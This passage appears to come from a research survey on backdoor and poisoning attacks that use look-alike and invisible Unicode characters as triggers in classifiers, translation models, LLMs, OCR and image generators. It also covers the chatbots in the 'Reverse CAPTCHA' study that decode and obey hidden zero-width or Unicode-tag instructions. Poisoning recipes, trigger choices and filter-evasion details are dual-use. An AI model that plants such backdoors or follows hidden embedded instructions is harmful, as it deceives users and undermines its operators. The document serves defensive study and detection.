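| Comment filter | At least 97%, 3% poisoned | Both, but the 97% is from generated sentences | 98.65% with three letters at the front |
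| Translation | 95.1%, under 0.5% poisoned | Generated sentences | Nearly 100%, 0.05% poisoned |
| Question answering | 91.12%, 27 poisoned examples | Look-alike letters | The same |

The abstract therefore understates how well look-alike letters worked in translation, where they needed about a tenth as much poison as the generated sentences.

### When the trigger moves

Li and colleagues also trained the translation model with the trigger at the front and tested it with the trigger elsewhere. With three letters, the success rate was 99.8% at the front, 35.6% at random positions and 5.7% at the end. With one letter, it fell from 87.6% at the front to 0.1% at the end. The model had evidently learned to respond to unknown text at the start of a sentence rather than to unknown text in general. In question answering, though, a backdoor trained at one position could still work at another. One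 possible reason for the difference is that the poisoned translations always began with the attacker's sentence, which may have tied the first words of the output to the first words of the input.

Li and colleagues suggest that a defender who suspects this kind of attack should add triggers to a sample of inputs, count the unexpected outputs, and treat the model as backdoored if their share exceeds 90% or 95%. A defender who put look-alikes only at the end of sentences would have measured 5.7% on the translation model and declared it safe, so it would be better to try several positions. Even 5.7% is suspicious when the unexpected output is a sentence about an election that no clean model would add.

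### One letter that controls an image

In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, and a diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a picture that matches the embeddings. Developers often download the encoder separately, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, put a backdoor in this encoder and left the rest of the system unchanged. In their illustration, a prompt asks for a boat on a lake, but one Cyrillic о in the prompt makes the system produce a picture of the singer Rick Astley instead.

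They started with two copies of the clean encoder and trained only one of them. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}\cos\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}\cos\big(E(y_t),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

E is the clean encoder and Ẽ is the copy in training. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The first sum trains the copy to embed clean prompts w as the original does. The second trains it to embed a prompt with the trigger, v ⊕ t, as if it were the attacker's prompt y_t. The weight β balances the two. Without the first sum, the copy became almost useless on clean prompts.

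An attack success rate doesn't suit this task well, because a picture can partly match the attacker's prompt. Struppek and colleagues used several other measures, including FID, which compares generated images with real photographs and is lower for better images. The table gives averages for five encoders, each with one backdoor triggered by a Cyrillic о.

| Measure | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoders |
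|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the attacker's prompt | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Similarity to the clean encoder on clean prompts | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| FID on clean prompts | 17.05 | 17.54 |
| Accuracy when used to classify photographs | 69.82% | 69.24% |

The generated images changed along with the embeddings. Struppek and colleagues scored how well images from triggered prompts matched the attacker's prompt, and the average was 30.8. Images from a clean system given the attacker's prompts directly scored 30.3, and those from an encoder trained without the second sum scored 15.7.

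Each encoder was trained on 3,200 poisoned prompts and 12,800 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 20%. Using more poisoned prompts brought no further improvement. The attacker in this scenario trains the encoder and offers it for download. Such a high rate would be implausible for an attacker who could only post text on websites.

Greek, Korean and Armenian letters shaped like an o worked as well as the Cyrillic one. Struppek and colleagues also put 32 backdoors into a single encoder, each with its own character and target, and most of the targets still appeared. CLIP's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which evidently gives these characters different tokens. If BERT turned them all into [UNK], they could not trigger separate backdoors in it.

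The attack sometimes left parts of the original prompt in place, and some pictures required replacing more than one letter. Someone must also insert the trigger. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool for improving prompts could do this, since its users expect it to change their wording.

The backdoor could still affect some clean prompts despite the small change in FID, because FID is calculated across 10,000 captions on many subjects and could miss a change limited to a few subjects. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) looks for such changes in the same attack by testing trigger-free prompts related to the attacker's target, such as requests for black-and-white pictures when the backdoor adds that style.

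### Later work on image generators

Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, split the backdoor between the encoder and the diffusion model. A Cyrillic а in the prompt is meant to have an effect only if a developer combines the two poisoned parts. With both in place, the letter triggered Van Gogh-style images 94.24% of the time, according to an image classifier. When the target was a specific picture, the output's structural similarity to it was 0.94, where 1 means identical. In a similar test with a clean encoder and the poisoned diffusion model, the score was 0.11. Someone who downloads one part and checks only the images it produces could therefore miss the backdoor.

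Jiang and colleagues also tested three detection methods on 3,000 prompts, 60 of them with triggers. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the triggers and raises few false alarms. The scores were between 87% and 98% for backdoors that replaced the whole picture, including the Rickrolling one, but between 13% and 18% for those that changed only the style or another attribute. The methods rely on the trigger dominating the picture, so they miss triggers with subtler effects.

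Other researchers have used letters that look slightly different from the ones they replace. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) rebuilt the Rickrolling attack with six triggers, including õ, á and the Greek α. In *BlackMirror* (2026), the prompt "a phôto of a dog" produces a cat. *BlackMirror* describes the ô as visually indiscernible, but a careful reader can see the accent.

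Some newer attacks use no special characters, so a filter that looks for foreign letters would miss them. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) uses a sentence structure as the trigger, and *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a meaning that can be worded in many ways.

### Letters that already carry associations

An image generator without a backdoor may also react to a look-alike letter. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine". When they replaced the "A" with the Greek capital that looks the same, the pictures showed Greek architecture, and two resembled Athens. "A photo of a flag" tended to produce American flags, but with a Greek "A" it produced Greek ones. Replacing the "o" in "A photo of an actress" with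 a Korean letter led to stereotyped Korean faces and clothing.

They traced the effect to the text encoder, which probably learned it from web captions in which Greek letters usually accompany Greek subjects. To measure the association, they compared words such as "Washington" and "Western" (set X) with words such as "Athens" and "Hellenic" (set Y):

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

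Here s(w) is the word's average similarity to a set of Latin letters minus its average similarity to a set of Greek ones. The gap between the two groups of words, measured in standard deviations, is d, which is zero if the encoder makes no such association. For CLIP, d was 1.81 for Greek, 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Arabic and 1.61 for Korean, all statistically significant. An encoder trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association for any of these scripts.

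A developer who sees a Cyrillic о change a picture therefore can't conclude that the encoder has a backdoor. The associations vary between versions, so any comparison with a clean encoder has to use the same version. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the effect of the Cyrillic letter almost disappeared, while the effect of the Korean letter seemed to grow. The Rickrolling experiment made this kind of comparison, and the clean encoder's score of 0.22 shows that the Cyrillic о did not lead to the attackers' chosen images without the backdoor.

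Cultural associations usually leave the subject of the picture in place and can fade in long, detailed prompts, so a letter that turns every prompt into the same unrelated scene is much more likely to be a trigger. A backdoor that makes a Cyrillic letter add snow and onion domes would be harder to recognise, because the model's owner could easily mistake it for a bias in the training data.

Struppek and colleagues also removed nearly all of the associations for five look-alike letters by training the encoder to give a prompt containing one of them the same embedding as the all-Latin version. This raised FID only from 17.05 to 17.22. The method closely resembles the one that planted the Rickrolling backdoor, but with the harmless prompt as the target, so it might remove such a backdoor too. A backdoored encoder still handles all-Latin prompts correctly, so it could supply the correct embeddings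 itself. However, the defender would have to include the trigger letter in the training, and the experiment covered only clean encoders.

### How well the letters hide

Look-alike letters are hard to notice only if the attacker chooses them carefully. Li and colleagues picked substitutes at random for their translation attack. In their example, the first three letters of "Unfortunately" become a bold italic U, a Gothic n and a typewriter-style f, all from Unicode's mathematical symbols. A reader could easily notice this mixture, but would be far less likely to notice a Cyrillic о in a font that draws it like the Latin o.

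Li and colleagues concede that a word-error checker can easily find their look-alike letters, which is why they developed their second trigger, the generated sentence. Their only objections to the checker are that it takes time and may delete characters that belong in a mathematical formula.

A program can also look for words that mix alphabets. It would flag "mоvie" with a Cyrillic о but not the Russian word "Москва" (Moscow). This check doesn't need a list of look-alikes, which helps because the official list is incomplete. Deng and colleagues' image-recognition model predicted 8,452 look-alikes that were not on it, and a random sample suggested that some of these were real.

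This check can also miss look-alikes. An attacker can replace the whole word "a" with the Cyrillic а, so the word doesn't mix scripts. Unicode also classes the mathematical letters as common to all scripts, so a simple check would not count the Gothic n as foreign. A defender can catch both by flagging every letter outside the expected alphabet, or by mapping look-alikes back to Latin.

Defences designed for other triggers may do worse than these simple checks. Jiang and colleagues tested ONION, which deletes words that seem out of place, on prompts with a Cyrillic а. A search for Cyrillic letters would have found all the triggers, but ONION removed only 26% to 31% of them, and its stricter settings clearly reduced image quality.

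### False activation in mixed-script text

A Cyrillic о can appear in an English prompt, which an attacker who uses it as a trigger may not expect. For example, a user might ask for "a shop sign that says Молоко" (milk), a word with three of them. About 11% of the letters in Russian text are о, so a Russian phrase of 20 letters has roughly a 90% chance of containing at least one.

Struppek and colleagues trained their encoder with the Cyrillic о inside otherwise English words. If the clean prompts contained little or no Russian, the encoder was not trained to ignore the letter in Russian words, so a Russian phrase could also set off the backdoor. An attacker could reduce this risk by adding clean examples with Russian text, so that only an о between Latin letters predicts the target. Struppek and colleagues did not measure false activation, so how often it happens is unknown.

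Accented letters are riskier triggers because they appear in ordinary text. "Hôtel de Ville" contains ô, "Málaga" contains á, and many Portuguese and Estonian words contain õ. In one of the rebuilt Rickrolling models, á triggered a picture of a whale leaping out of the water, so a request for a picture of a street in Málaga might produce the whale instead. The Greek α carries a similar risk because it is common in scientific terms such as "α-helix".

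People can also mix alphabets inside a word by forgetting to switch keyboard layouts. On the standard Russian keyboard, the Cyrillic с is on the same key as the Latin c, so the mistake looks correct. The Cyrillic о is on the same key as the Latin j, so this mistake is less likely to put it where a Latin o belongs. A backdoor triggered by the Cyrillic о would therefore activate by accident less often than one triggered by the Cyrillic с. Documents can also contain deliberate look-alikes, for instance when their owners use them as hidden ownership marks.

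Like any trigger that becomes [UNK], the one in the backdoored comment filter could be set off by accident, for example by a comment that begins with an unfamiliar emoji or name. Most of these activations would go unnoticed, because the backdoor only labels comments harmless and most comments are harmless anyway. The visible failures would be abusive comments that the filter let through.

### Few tests on current language models

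Few published studies, even from 2025 and 2026, test look-alike triggers in chatbots and other text-generating models. Recent work mostly uses other triggers. *GradSentry* (2026) reviews attacks that use rare words, fixed sentences, grammar and writing style, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists similar ones. Khilar's experiments in November 2026 used visible phrases.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that keeps a model reasoning without reaching an answer. It recommends look-alike letters as the trigger for attackers who want to escape human inspection. The harmful effect comes from a specially trained embedding, which the trigger only carries into the model, so the attack provides little evidence about whether a model would learn a look-alike trigger from poisoned text.

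The 2021 results don't transfer directly to these models either. Li and colleagues relied on the tokenizer turning every random substitute into the same [UNK] token, but a byte-level tokenizer would turn different substitutes into different token sequences. The model might still learn to respond to any foreign letter inside an English word, but an attacker would probably need fewer examples if the letter were fixed, as in the Rickrolling attack.

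Current chatbots may also recognise which character a look-alike replaces. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) tried to make exam questions that chatbots would misread, but found that most popular models recognised many look-alikes and treated them as the original characters. Other look-alikes still caused misreadings, including a substitute for the digit 7 that Google's Gemini could not identify. Recognising the original character would not necessarily protect a model from a backdoor, because the model still has to detect the substitution, and poisoned training could teach it to treat that substitution as a trigger.

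## Invisible and control characters as triggers

Invisible characters don't change the text on screen, so they are harder to spot than look-alike letters, but many tokenizers still pass them to the model. Researchers have used them to plant backdoors in text classifiers and a translation system. The best evidence from generative models comes from the method for tracing copied documents, which trains a model to respond to one invisible sequence with another.

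### What the characters are for

Each of these characters has an ordinary use, which affects how often it appears in clean text and so how often it would trigger a backdoor by accident.

| Group | Code points | Category | Job | Text that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes | U+0000–U+001F, U+007F–U+009F | Cc | Tabs, line breaks and commands for old devices | All scripts, for tabs and line breaks |
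| Zero-width space | U+200B | Cf | Allows a line break | Thai, Khmer, Myanmar, Japanese |
| Word joiner and its predecessor | U+2060, U+FEFF | Cf | Forbids a line break | Occasional formulas and compounds |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner | U+200C, U+200D | Cf | Separates or connects neighbouring characters | Persian, Indic scripts, emoji |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Mn | Requests a particular form of the character before it | Emoji, some Chinese and Japanese characters |
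| Tag characters | U+E0001, U+E0020–U+E007F | Cf | Once labelled the language of a text | A few flag emoji |
| Directional controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Cf | Sets the reading direction | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with other scripts |

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* gives meanings to only ten of the 65 control codes, including the tab and the line feed, and leaves the rest to the programs that use them. Most of the other 55 hardly ever appear in modern prose.

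Thai and Khmer are written without visible spaces between words, so a zero-width space can mark where a line may break. The character can have a visible effect when software spreads letters out to fill a line. The software should add the extra space on both sides of the zero-width space too; otherwise, the neighbouring letters end up too close together.

U+FEFF was once the only character that prevented a line break without adding width, but its main use is as a byte order mark, which some programs put at the start of a file. A backdoor triggered by U+FEFF at the start of a text could therefore activate on ordinary files.

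Some languages need the joiners. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, six Persian letters spell "names", but adding a zero-width non-joiner between the fourth and fifth changes the meaning to "a letter" (the kind sent by mail). The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without a non-joiner. In Sinhala, the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" takes an unacceptable form without a zero-width joiner. In Latin text, the non-joiner stops fonts from merging f and i into one glyph, according to UnicodeFYI's *Zero Width Non-Joiner (ZWNJ)*.

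Emoji use characters from three of the groups. The emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a computer. The red heart is usually an older heart symbol followed by the variation selector U+FE0F, and the flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by tag characters. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling*, there are 256 variation selectors, and most have no visible effect in almost all contexts.

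A backdoor that fired on every zero-width joiner would therefore affect many social media posts, and one that fired on every zero-width non-joiner would affect much Persian text. The model would learn to ignore these ordinary uses only if the clean training examples included some, as with the Cyrillic о in Russian words.

### The 2021 attack on classifiers

In a 2021 revision of *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues added an invisible trigger built from 24 zero-width characters and 31 control characters. They tested it on the same models they had used for misspellings, which were LSTM networks for the IMDB and Amazon reviews and BERT for SST-5. The table compares the attack success rates of the two triggers when they were placed at the end of a text and half of the training examples were poisoned.

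| Dataset | Model | Random misspelling | Invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Amazon | LSTM | 92.3% | 99.3% |
| SST-5 | BERT | 99.8% | 100% |

The invisible trigger did better on all three datasets, most clearly on the Amazon reviews. One likely reason is that an invisible character inside a word always makes the word unknown to a model with a word vocabulary, while a random edit sometimes produces another known word, such as "fill" from "film".

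The BERT result requires a tokenizer without the standard clean-up, which would have deleted the trigger.

Chen and colleagues found that the attack works at poisoning rates far below 50%, which matters because few attackers could poison half of a training set. On SST-5, the invisible trigger reached 90% success at a poisoning rate of 3%, compared with 4% for a trigger that changes a sentence's grammar and 6% for one that substitutes a word.

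They also planted the backdoor in an English-to-German translation model, using a dataset of about 4.6 million sentence pairs. In the poisoned pairs, the English sentence started with the trigger and the German translation contained an extra phrase. An attack counted as successful only if the whole phrase appeared in the output.

When more than 0.6% of the pairs (about 27,000) were poisoned, the invisible trigger worked more than 90% of the time, and translation quality fell by less than 0.2 BLEU points. The look-alike attack on translation used a similar number of poisoned pairs (20,421), but their share of the data was about 12 times smaller. This is another sign that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage.

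Chen and colleagues also proposed mutation testing, a defence that doesn't require finding the trigger. The defender makes several copies of an input, changes random words in each and compares the model's outputs. The outputs should vary with the words if the input is clean, but stay the same if it contains the trigger, unless a change happens to remove it.

The preliminary tests covered only simpler triggers, so it is unclear how well the method detects invisible ones. The method may also raise false alarms, because a review full of insults is likely to remain negative after a few random changes.

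### An invisible cue and an invisible reply

A generative model has to produce text rather than just choose a label, as a classifier does. In their work on document marks, Li and colleagues trained such models to recognise one invisible sequence and write another.

They started with the 130 characters that had passed their visibility check and removed nine directional controls, which left 121. All 121 are in Unicode category Cc or Cf, so none is a variation selector. A mark has eight groups of four characters. The first five groups are the cue, and the last three are the reply.

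Li and colleagues divided each document into sections and hid the groups at the ends of words, about eight words apart. The cue and the reply are mostly in different sections, so a tester can show a model the cue without revealing the reply.

| Text | Hidden groups, in order |
|---|---|
| First section | Cue 1, cue 2, cue 3, cue 4, then the same again |
| Second section | Cue 5, reply 1, reply 2, reply 3, then the same again |
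| Test prompt | The whole first section, then the second section as far as cue 5 |
| Successful output | Reply 1, reply 2, reply 3 |

The main tests used two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. Forty of the documents contained a mark, or 60 when Mistral was trained on blog posts. The fine-tuning method was LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small matrices added to the original weights and leaving those weights unchanged. Each model was trained on the data three times.

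For each test prompt, the model wrote up to 200 tokens. Li and colleagues removed the visible characters from the output and searched the rest for the 12 characters of the reply. They repeated this with 99 other marks that they had not put in the training data. They counted a mark as detected only if it produced at least one reply and scored higher than all 99 unused marks. An unused mark would pass this test by chance at most 1% of the time.

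The tests covered five marks for each combination of model and collection, 30 in all. Of these, 29 were detected, a rate of 96.7%. The exception was a mark in Mistral's news articles that never produced its reply. The unused marks produced no replies in more than 100,000 trials.

The next table gives the share of prompts that produced the full reply, for different numbers of marked documents.

| Marked documents | Mistral, poems | LLaMA, poems | Mistral, news | LLaMA, news |
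|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46.4% | 46.2% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 87.5% | 75.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 89.8% |

The share was near zero with few marked documents, then rose steeply as more were added. For Mistral on news articles, the mark went from hardly ever working to usually working with 20 more marked documents.

Adding unmarked documents had no consistent effect. Li and colleagues kept the number of marked documents fixed and added unmarked ones, so that the marked share of the training set fell from 6% to 0.25%. For Mistral on news articles, the reply rate was about 25% with 1,000 documents, 74% with 3,000 and about 25% with 9,000. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but swings this large could hide a moderate decline.

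One model can also learn many marks. When Li and colleagues put 50 different marks into a set of 5,000 documents, Mistral's reply rate rose above 85% on all three collections, compared with roughly 50% to 70% for a single mark. Practice in writing the invisible characters of one mark may help a model learn the others.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a larger and newer model, showed the same trend, with rates that started lower but also became high as the number of marks grew. Each mark in this test appeared in 100 documents, so 50 marks would have filled the whole set of 5,000. The highest rates for this model are therefore weak evidence of how well small amounts of poison work.

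Single invisible characters worked poorly in preliminary trials. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a very short group of invisible characters as noise, while the end of a very long one loses its connection to the words before it. The model had to recognise the cue and write the reply exactly, and either step could have failed. A backdoor that produces visible text requires only the first step, so these trials don't rule out single-character triggers in generative models.

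### How far the experiment resembles an attack

The marks work like a backdoor. The marked documents serve as poisoned examples, the cue as the trigger and the reply as the planted output.

Li and colleagues took their test prompts from documents the models had trained on, whereas a backdoor has to work on new text. The visible words around the cue may have helped the models remember the reply, and the researchers report no tests with the cue in unfamiliar text.

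The 100,000 trials with unused marks are also limited evidence about false activation. In each trial, Li and colleagues looked only for the unused mark's own reply. There are about 10²⁵ possible replies, so a model would almost never write a particular one it had not seen. They don't report how often a wrong cue, or the same passage with no cue, produced the real reply. This doesn't matter for an audit, because the real reply is evidence of training whatever prompted it, but in a backdoor it would be a false activation.

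Each marked document also contained many examples for the model to learn from. A marked poem had about ten runs of four groups and a marked news article had about 46, with the reply following half the runs in each. Over three passes through 40 documents, a model was trained on the reply roughly 600 times in the poems and 2,800 times in the news articles. An attacker who put one trigger in each of 40 documents would give the model far fewer examples, and might need many more documents.

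The experiment also doesn't show whether invisible triggers learned from web text would survive the rest of a model's training. Li and colleagues make no claim about large-scale pretraining, training on human feedback or some forms of full fine-tuning, all of which might weaken the marks. The characters would often reach the model, since most of the public data-cleaning pipelines that Li and colleagues tested leave them in place. But Hu and colleagues used a trigger just as rare in ordinary text, a row of Japanese full stops, and after further training it worked on only about a tenth of prompts.

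### A backdoor that writes invisible characters

An invisible character can also be the output of a backdoor with a visible trigger. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) planted such a backdoor in an optical character recognition (OCR) model, which converts pictures of text into characters. When the image contains a small patch of pixels on or beside the letter "a", the model outputs "a" followed by a zero-width joiner. The extracted text looks correct, but the extra character can cause errors in translation software or a comment filter that processes the text next.

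Conti and colleagues made 5,000 images of sentences from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts and used them to train Calamari, an open-source OCR program. They tried four patches, grey or coloured, either covering the letter or to its right. They trained 60 models, three for each combination of patch and poisoning rate, using five rates from 0% to 100%.

Their headline result is a success rate of about 90%, but they define success in an unusual way:

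$$\text{ASR} = \frac{T + (100 - E)}{2}$$

T is the percentage of triggers that the model recognises. E is the percentage of errors in the rest of the text, after any invisible characters are removed. A clean model recognises no triggers but still scores close to 50%, because it makes few errors in the rest of the text. A score of 90% means the backdoored model recognised 80% of the triggers if it made no other errors, and somewhat more if it did.

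Conti and colleagues reached 90% only with poisoning rates above 60%, and 100% is the only rate they list in that range. They argue that an attacker can poison this much of the data because the visible text in every example is still correct. Even so, the attack suits someone who supplies the finished OCR model better than someone who can add only a few pictures to its training data.

Patches beside the letter worked better than patches on top of it. Italic fonts were more vulnerable than bold ones, probably because thick strokes interfere with the patch.

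The error rate on clean pictures stayed below 20% and rose only slightly with more poison, but this doesn't rule out false activations. The letter "a" makes up roughly 6% of English text, counting spaces, so a model that wrote a joiner after every "a", with or without a patch, would add only about six percentage points to its error rate. When every picture was poisoned, the training data may have contained few examples of "a" without a patch, leaving the model little from which to learn the difference.

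This backdoor would be easy to detect in an English document. OCR output from English text without emoji should not contain a zero-width joiner, so a simple search would find it.

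## What the same characters do to a model that was never poisoned

Look-alike and invisible characters can change the output of a model that has no backdoor. Attributing every changed output to the backdoor therefore overstates its effect, sometimes greatly.

### Subtracting the clean model's errors

Suppose a researcher adds a zero-width space to 1,000 negative film reviews. A poisoned model labels 970 of them positive, as the attacker wants. A clean model, trained in the same way but without the poison, labels 200 of the same altered reviews positive. The table shows the results with and without the trigger. All the numbers are invented.

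| Share of negative reviews labelled positive | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 5% | 20% |
| Poisoned model | 5% | 97% |

The clean model gets 5% of the reviews wrong without the invisible character and another 15% wrong when it is added. The backdoor accounts for the remaining 77 percentage points of the 97% success rate.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, call this the attack success rate difference:

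$$\text{ASRD} = \big|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,\big|$$

Here f_p is the poisoned model, f_c is the clean one, and T_p is the set of triggered inputs that both receive.

Shen and colleagues re-examined earlier attacks by comparing poisoned models with clean ones. With fixed words as triggers, a poisoned BERT model gave the attacker's label every time and a clean one 8% to 9% of the time, so the backdoor was real. With poetic style as the trigger, a clean hate-speech detector already gave the attacker's label to 88.55% of the rewritten texts, and poisoning raised this only to 90.04%. They found that some rewritten texts were unlike anything in the training data, and that others had changed meaning so much that the attacker's label was correct. Invisible and look-alike characters don't change the meaning, but they can make a text unlike the training data.

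The difference can also make a backdoor look weak, because a high clean rate leaves little room for an increase. In a sentiment test with poetic rewrites, the rate was 79.45% on the clean model and 93.35% on the poisoned one. The increase is only 13.9 points, but poisoning made the attack succeed on at least two thirds of the texts where it had failed against the clean model. Reporting both rates is therefore better than reporting only the difference.

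The control matters most when a clean model already makes the errors the attacker wants. Filters tend to classify altered spam as harmless, which is also the label a spammer would choose for a backdoor. Salman and colleagues measured this in three text-message filtering apps for phones that they had not poisoned. The table gives the apps' accuracy on spam.

| App | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
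|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

If someone planted a backdoor in Mezo to let through spam with look-alike letters, a tester without a control would attribute the 58.8% that the app already missed to the backdoor.

The choice of control also affects the result. Salman and colleagues tested seven downloadable spam detectors, whose accuracy on spam with invisible characters ranged from 17.6% to 91.3%. One detector did better when some words in the spam contained an extra visible letter (89.0%, up from 78.3%). A control should therefore have the same design, tokenizer and training data as the suspect model, apart from the poison. If no such model exists, using several similar models as controls is safer than using one.

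### Zero-width characters in commercial services

In 2021, Pajola and Conti tested 12 text-analysis and translation services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They altered 1,094 hateful messages as in their sentiment experiment, inserting either one zero-width space per negative word or one between every two letters. The characters affected 11 services, eight of them strongly.

The table gives median results for ten services. For the first six, the number is the service's score for toxic, offensive or negative content. For the translators, it is how similar the output is to the translation of the unaltered message, where 1 means identical.

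| Service | Unaltered | One per negative word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Amazon Translate | 1 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
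| Google Translate | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| IBM Language Translator | 1 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Microsoft Translator | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The other two, IBM tools that detect a writer's tone and personality, both gave different answers for the altered text. Pajola and Conti reported the problem to all four companies, so the figures describe the services as they were when tested.

Pajola and Conti's attack could make a message seem less negative, but it gave them little control over the output. They could not make a service assign a particular label, and they had not chosen the translation when Google Translate turned an altered "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you".

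### Searching for the most damaging edit

An attacker gains more control by trying many edits and keeping the best. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues did this in *Bad Characters* (2021, conference version 2022) with four kinds of edit. One used invisible characters, another look-alike letters, and a third directional controls. The fourth, deletion, added a visible character followed by a backspace, so the character disappeared from the screen but stayed in the stored text.

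For each text, a program without access to the model's weights tried different edits and compared the model's outputs. One edit often reduced a model's performance significantly, and three made most models useless. A deletion counts as one edit but takes two characters, and a reordering takes ten.

In one example, a clean model judged with 99.8% confidence that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicts "I am beyond proud." Inserting five zero-width spaces cut that confidence to 0.3%.

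Boucher (2024) gives the full results in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*. The systems came from Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

| Task | Systems | Texts | Effect of up to five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-French translation | Facebook, Google, Microsoft | 500 for Facebook, 20 for each of the others | Quality fell further with more edits |
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM, Google | 250 for IBM, 50 for Google | IBM's performance fell by up to 75% |
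| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Facebook | 500, or 100 when aiming for a chosen label | Chosen label up to 80.0% of the time |
| Finding names in text | BERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | Chosen label up to 90.2% of the time |
| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT model on Hugging Face | 500 | Chosen label up to 79.2% of the time |

About a third of the attempts behind the 80.0% figure would have succeeded without any edits, because Boucher targeted each of three labels in turn, including the correct one.

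Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity detector or on the last two models in the table. Boucher suggests that the training data contained such characters or that the tokenizers ignored them. For the BERT model, the tokenizer is the more likely reason, because BERT's tokenizer deletes zero-width characters by default.

An attacker can often get a chosen label from a clean classifier, so getting that label doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Boucher's program searched for new edits for every text, whereas a backdoor responds to the same trigger in texts the attacker has never tested. An evaluator should therefore choose the trigger first and apply it unchanged to new texts. The evaluator still needs a clean model as a control, because Boucher found that the first or second random edit often worked, particularly on classifiers.

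Hidden characters can act as a trigger in a search engine that nobody has poisoned. In Boucher's example, someone promotes an unproven drug on websites that always write its name with the same hidden change, and posts the altered name on social media. People who copy that name into a search engine find mainly the promoter's websites, while people who type it find ordinary results. As in a backdoor, a specific trigger produces a specific output, but the cause is the web pages in the index, so removing them would stop the attack without any change to the search engine.

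### Models that decode hidden messages

In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (March 2026), Marcus Graves tested whether five chatbots decode invisible text. Graves asked them 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. The instruction was encoded in zero-width binary or Unicode Tags. Graves counted a model as complying only if it gave the hidden answer and not the correct one.

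Some prompts also contained a hint, which either named the hidden characters or fully explained the code. In half of the conditions, the model could write and run Python programs. The table shows how often each model complied, averaged over all hint levels. The last two columns combine the results with and without Python.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Zero-width binary | Unicode Tags |
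|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Access to Python made the largest difference because a model could write a short program to decode the messages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed most clearly when they had both Python and a hint. GPT-5.2 then followed about 70% of the messages in binary but almost none in Unicode Tags, while Claude Opus 4 followed every message in Tags and 48% to 68% of those in binary. Unlike Anthropic's other models, Haiku did slightly better on binary than on Tags. Graves suspects that tokenizers and training data explain the pattern but did not test this.

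The averages overstate the risk from a web page or email written by a stranger, who normally can't add a hint to the model's instructions. Without a hint, the models complied at most 1.1% of the time, or at most 11% when they had Python. The higher figures with hints mainly measure what the models can decode when told how.

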